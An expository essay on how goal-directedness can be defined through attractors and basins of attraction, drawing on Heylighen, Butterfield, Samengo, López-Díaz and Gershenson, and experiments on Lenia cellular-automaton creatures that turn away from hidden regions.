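If the share in blue starts at 60 per cent, it rises to 65, 72, 80, 90 and 97 per cent, and soon almost everybody wears blue. If it starts at 40 per cent, it falls in the same way until almost everybody wears green. "All blue" and "all green" are *attractors*, states that the school moves to from all nearby states and then stays in. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all states that lead to it. Shares above 50 per cent form the basin of "all blue", and shares below 50 per cent form that of "all green".

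If a prankster swaps 30 per cent of the caps in an all-blue school for green ones, more than 99 per cent of pupils are wearing blue again four days later, but if she swaps 55 per cent, every pupil ends up in green.

A basin is close to what Nagel called the G-states, the states that have G or lead to it. When Rudner asked how many starting combinations lead to each end state, he was asking about the size of that state's basin.

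### Heylighen's proposal

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) proposes that a goal is an attractor of a system far from equilibrium. The proposal doesn't require a designer, vital force, conscious intention or cause in the future. He reviews five features that earlier writers had used to define goal-directedness, and argues that an attractor explains all of them. The school, which isn't one of his examples, shows how each feature follows from an attractor.

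| Feature | In the school | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Equifinality (different starts, same end) | 60, 75 and 90 per cent all lead to "all blue" | All three shares are in the same basin |
| Plasticity (different routes) | Any group of pupils can be the first to change caps | Many paths run through the basin, and all of them end at the attractor |
| Persistence (return after a disturbance) | The share climbs back after the smaller prank | The prank leaves the school in the same basin |
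| Concerted action (the parts' changes fit together) | Every classroom turns blue, although nobody organises it | The attractor is a state of the whole school |
| Negative feedback | A 30 per cent shortfall of blue caps shrinks to 22, 12 and 4 per cent | Close to an attractor of this kind, departures shrink |

The last row depends on where we measure from. Near 50 per cent, the same rule produces positive feedback, because a small lead for either colour grows.

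Heylighen concludes that such a system automatically compensates for disturbances as long as they leave it in the same basin. The compensatory-law account can therefore use the basin to determine which changes a system can offset. The investigator no longer has to list them herself, although she still has to choose the variables and know the law.

### Entering a goal state and staying there

The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield gave a formal version of part of this idea. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, was modelling a kind of control that the cosmologist George Ellis had described, in which an organism's goals can change with its experience. In the model, an individual's goal at each step depends on its own history and on that of its environment. Let sₙ be the individual's state at step n, and gₙ its goal at that step. Butterfield requires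 that if sₙ = gₙ, then at every later step m

sₘ = gₙ and gₘ = gₙ

The first equation means that an individual that enters its goal state stays there forever. The second means that its goal doesn't change afterwards. According to Butterfield, the two together "encode the idea that a goal-state is an attractor".

The thermostat room's loop of four descriptions meets this condition, but the property of being at 20 degrees does not.

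An attractor must draw a system toward it as well as keep it there. Butterfield's individual moves at random until it reaches its goal. With a fixed goal and 27 equally likely states, it needs 27 steps on average and arrives within 100 steps about 98 per cent of the time. But it never gets closer along the way, because a state that resembles the goal is no more likely to lead there than any other. A fly that moves around at random until it lands on flypaper does the same, and few people would call the flypaper its goal. Butterfield concedes that such random movement doesn't deserve the name "control" or "feedback". He says that the model could include rules that reduce the distance to the goal, but that this would require more notation.

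### Why Heylighen excludes systems at equilibrium

A marble in a bowl also has an attractor and a basin, so Heylighen's definition would include it if it left out the words "far from equilibrium". A system is at thermodynamic equilibrium when no flow of energy or matter is left to change it, as with a cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature. A heated room in winter can also have a steady temperature, but heat is always passing through it, and it cools as soon as the heating stops.

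Heylighen justifies the restriction by saying that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". This is a weak reason if the aim is to replace intuition with mathematics. A better reason is that death is also an attractor. A drowned swimmer's body cools to the temperature of the lake, whatever temperature it started at. Without the restriction, we would have to say that a human body has a second preferred temperature after death.

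The restriction still admits many systems, including a candle flame, which is far from equilibrium and recovers its shape after a light puff of air. The stricter account in *Bridging the Gap* (2025) treats goals as a matter of degree. It says they arise when a system far from equilibrium acquires reliable, history-dependent information about its surroundings and uses it to keep itself going. A flame does not meet this condition because it stores no such information. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* instead requires that the system choose its direction, or at least appear to, unlike a leaf blown by the wind. Accepting the appearance of choice makes this test less useful, because the sceptic's worry was about appearances.

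### A moving pattern in Lenia

Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in 2019, is a cellular automaton, a simulated grid of cells that all change at once by the same local rule. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, the computer takes a weighted average U of the values around the cell, and a fixed growth function G turns that average into a rise or a fall:

new value = old value + Δt × G(U)

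Here Δt is the step size, and the computer sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. With some growth functions and starting grids, a small patch of active cells forms and glides across the grid while keeping roughly the same shape. Researchers call these patches creatures.

In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) took the patterns O2u (also known as the Orbium), K4s, K6s and S1s from Chan's catalogue and disturbed them by hiding regions of the grid. A cell near a hidden region averages only the neighbours that remain visible. For example, if a cell has four equally weighted neighbours with values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.4. If the last two are hidden, it becomes 0.7, whereas treating them as empty would give 0.35. A hidden region is therefore a gap in the information that reaches the cells around it, rather than a wall or an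 empty space.

The experimenters also needed a way to decide whether a distorted patch was still the same creature. They sorted the values of its active cells from highest to lowest and calculated the average difference from a standard list, made from 5,400 snapshots of the undisturbed pattern at 90 headings. The largest difference among those snapshots set the limit. A pattern had recovered if its difference, averaged over five successive frames, was below that limit, and it had died if its cell values added up to less than 0.01. Otherwise, it had grown without bound or turned into something else. Because the list leaves out the cells' positions, a scrambled creature would count as intact, but Cool and colleagues report that the measure reliably separates the outcomes they cared about.

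In the first experiment, each pattern started at the centre of ten environments with different hidden regions, facing each of 360 directions, for a total of 3,600 runs of 2,000 steps. Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from the hidden regions. The Orbium moved in a straight line until the neighbourhoods of its active cells began to overlap a hidden region. If the region was at its front right, it veered left, more sharply as it got closer. The Orbium survived longest on average, and S1s, which died when it met a hidden region, survived the shortest. Cool and colleagues named the turning *agnosiophobia*, or fear of the unknown, although nothing in the rule represents danger or steers the pattern.

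In the second experiment, they placed a permanent, hidden three-by-three-cell square over each active cell in turn and recorded how long the pattern took to recover, how distorted it became, and how much its heading changed.

| Pattern | Squares that destroyed it | Effect on heading | Behaviour in the first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2u | At the centre of the front edge and in the core | Some squares just in front of these turned it by nearly 180 degrees | Turned away, best when it approached at an angle |
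| K4s | A few, behind the places that turned it most | Either a slight turn or a reversal | Often followed an edge, and sometimes came back out in the opposite direction |
| K6s | None killed it, but some on its midline made it explode or change form | Weak turns | Often followed edges, and endured long periods partly hidden |
| S1s | Along most of the front | Little turning | Died |

A square on either flank turned a pattern toward the opposite side. The squares that turned it most were next to the lethal ones. Large turns happened only when the pattern took a long time to recover and was badly distorted as it did, though many long recoveries produced hardly any turn.

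Recovery might be slow in these cases for the same reason it can be slow in the school. When the school starts at 90 per cent blue, it takes two days to pass 99 per cent, but when it starts at 51 per cent, close to the edge of the basin, it takes twelve. Cool and colleagues think the squares that turn a pattern also push it close to the edge of its basin. They inferred this from the recoveries because there are far too many possible grids to map the edge directly.

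### What the pattern preserves

After a disturbance it survives, a creature regains its shape but not necessarily its heading. Its attractor is therefore a family of states that share a shape but vary in position and heading. Cool and colleagues call this *partial equifinality*, since different starting states lead to the same shape but to different headings. The creature has a preferred shape but no preferred heading, just as the thermostat room has a preferred temperature but no preferred heater setting.

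This makes it doubtful that avoiding hidden regions is a preference of its own. If an experimenter rotated an Orbium to face a distant hidden region, the Orbium would travel straight towards the region and correct nothing until its cells' neighbourhoods reached the edge. It corrects damage to its shape, and its heading changes as part of the repair. K6s fits this reading, because the squares never killed it and barely turned it. But the need to preserve a shape doesn't explain why the turn takes a creature away from the hidden region. Cool and colleagues say the direction of the turn is a property of each pattern and could have been different. S1s could face in any direction too, but small disturbances rarely turned it and often killed it.

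Their results count against making energy part of the definition. Lenia has no explicit energy variable, so Heylighen's restriction excludes the Orbium, even though it returns to its shape from many starting states, by different routes and after many disturbances. The computer's electricity doesn't justify including the Orbium, because a computer simulating a marble uses electricity too. Cool and colleagues object that the restriction could exclude any system with an unusual or hidden relationship to energy, however rich its behaviour. They would prefer one scale for everything from a ball in a bowl to a human being, based on the shape of the basin, the ways a system can vary within its attractor, and how disturbances shift it in those ways.

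However, dropping the restriction brings back the problem of death. When an Orbium dies, it leaves an empty grid. An empty grid stays empty, and every sufficiently faint pattern fades to it, so it is also an attractor. A scale based on the variety within an attractor would place the empty grid near the bottom, which seems right, but would still include it.

Cool and colleagues leave open whether the shape of a basin is enough to define a general measure of goal-directedness. They suggest only that persisting as a recognisable pattern is "perhaps" the creatures' goal. They also don't know why disturbances change the creatures' heading under some versions of Lenia's rule but not others, so nobody can yet tell from a rule alone whether its creatures will turn away. The evidence comes from four non-oscillating patterns and one kind of disturbance.

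### Where the observer draws the boundary

If many starting states lead to the same end state, you can't tell from the end state where the system started. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that this can happen only in part of the world, because the basic laws of physics are reversible and trajectories of the whole world never merge. A goal then appears only if an observer leaves out the things that carry away the information about the starting state.

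Samengo's example is a gas in a box with two chambers. A demon, from a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, operates a small door between them and lets molecules pass from right to left but never back, until all the gas is on the left. Suppose there are ten molecules and we record only which side each is on. The gas then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible starting arrangements and one final arrangement, so it appears to have the goal of shrinking into the left chamber. But the demon has to remember what it did with each molecule. If its final memory records where all ten began, there are 1,024 possible records. The gas and the demon together therefore go from 1,024 starting states to 1,024 different final states, and no longer appear to have a goal.

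Samengo puts this in terms of entropy, which here measures how many detailed states a system might be in. She holds that a system has a goal exactly when its entropy falls, and that its entropy can fall only if an observer draws its boundary in the right place. To reach its goal repeatedly, the system also needs a supply of order and a way to get rid of disorder. The demon, for instance, needs blank memory. Goal-directed systems therefore have a metabolism in this broad sense, even if they aren't alive, which gives some support to Heylighen's restriction.

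Her criterion is very broad. Even a cup of cooling tea meets it, because the tea loses entropy and reaches room temperature from many starting points. She accepts that the criterion requires little of the world and depends heavily on the observer. In practice, she thinks, observers speak of goals when doing so gives good predictions with little effort. If the demon worked only some of the time, saying that "the gas wants to shrink" would give bad predictions whenever it stopped.

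The argument shows that a claim about an attractor needs a boundary, just as a claim about a preferred state needs a list of variables. But, as with the choice of G in Nagel's definition, it doesn't follow that observers create the convergence. Once someone has drawn a boundary around the gas, it is a fact that 1,024 arrangements lead to one, and this would not be true for most other boundaries.

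Lenia is a useful comparison because its rule isn't reversible. If two cells have values of 0.02 and 0.05 and both should fall by 0.1, both stop at 0 and the difference between them is lost. Different grids can therefore lead to the same grid even when the description covers everything in the simulated world. The description does leave out the computer, which gives off the lost information as heat, and Samengo could raise this as an objection. But including the computer wouldn't change which grids lead to an Orbium.

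Some of Heylighen's colleagues try to derive the boundary from the interactions themselves. *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes* starts with a list of entities and reactions between them, without assuming that any of them form a system. It then counts as a system any part of this network that is an *organisation*, which roughly means that its reactions produce nothing outside the set and replace each member at least as fast as they use it up. Heylighen and Busseniers (2022), in *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks*, treat such organisations as attractors, and add that they must also be able to recover from disturbances to survive in a changing environment. This makes the boundary much less arbitrary, but the investigator still chooses which entities and reactions to list. The approach would also probably exclude thermostats, as the organisational account did.

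### Compensation without anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, accept that organisms compensate for disturbances roughly as Heylighen describes, but deny that this makes a system an agent. They consider it "too permissive" to treat returning to an attractor as sufficient for agency, since flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all return to a stable condition. On their account, a system is goal-directed when it maintains an organisation that keeps it viable, and it is an agent only if its internal processes also adjust how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures.

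The Orbium starts to turn before a hidden region covers any of its cells, because the region has already altered the averages at the Orbium's edge. An observer could easily mistake this reaction for anticipation. To test for anticipation, an experimenter could put a harmless mark a little way in front of every hidden region. An animal might learn to turn at the mark, but the Orbium could not, because Lenia's rule has no memory and a creature that has regained its shape keeps almost no trace of what happened to it, apart from its position and heading.

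The best reply for the attractor view is that anticipation is a way of reaching a preferred state, not part of what makes that state preferred. Suppose a woman hears that the night will be freezing and puts on a coat before going out. Her temperature never starts to fall, so her body has no departure to correct. But if the state description includes what she remembers and what she is wearing, the forecast changes those variables in a way that offsets the cold. The attractor is still a set of states in which her temperature is normal, and the coat lets her stay in its basin on nights that would otherwise have taken her out of it. López-Díaz and Gershenson list attractor-like compensation as one way to understand goal-directedness, so they could accept much of this reply and still reserve the word "agent" for systems that anticipate.

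The reply works only if the variables stay the same. López-Díaz and Gershenson also describe *open-ended* systems, which change the variables that determine whether they will survive. When the descendants of certain fish began to breathe air, their survival came to depend on the state of their lungs, which no description of their earlier ancestors would have included. A basin is a region in a fixed space of possible states, so a lineage that keeps adding variables to that space has no single basin to map.
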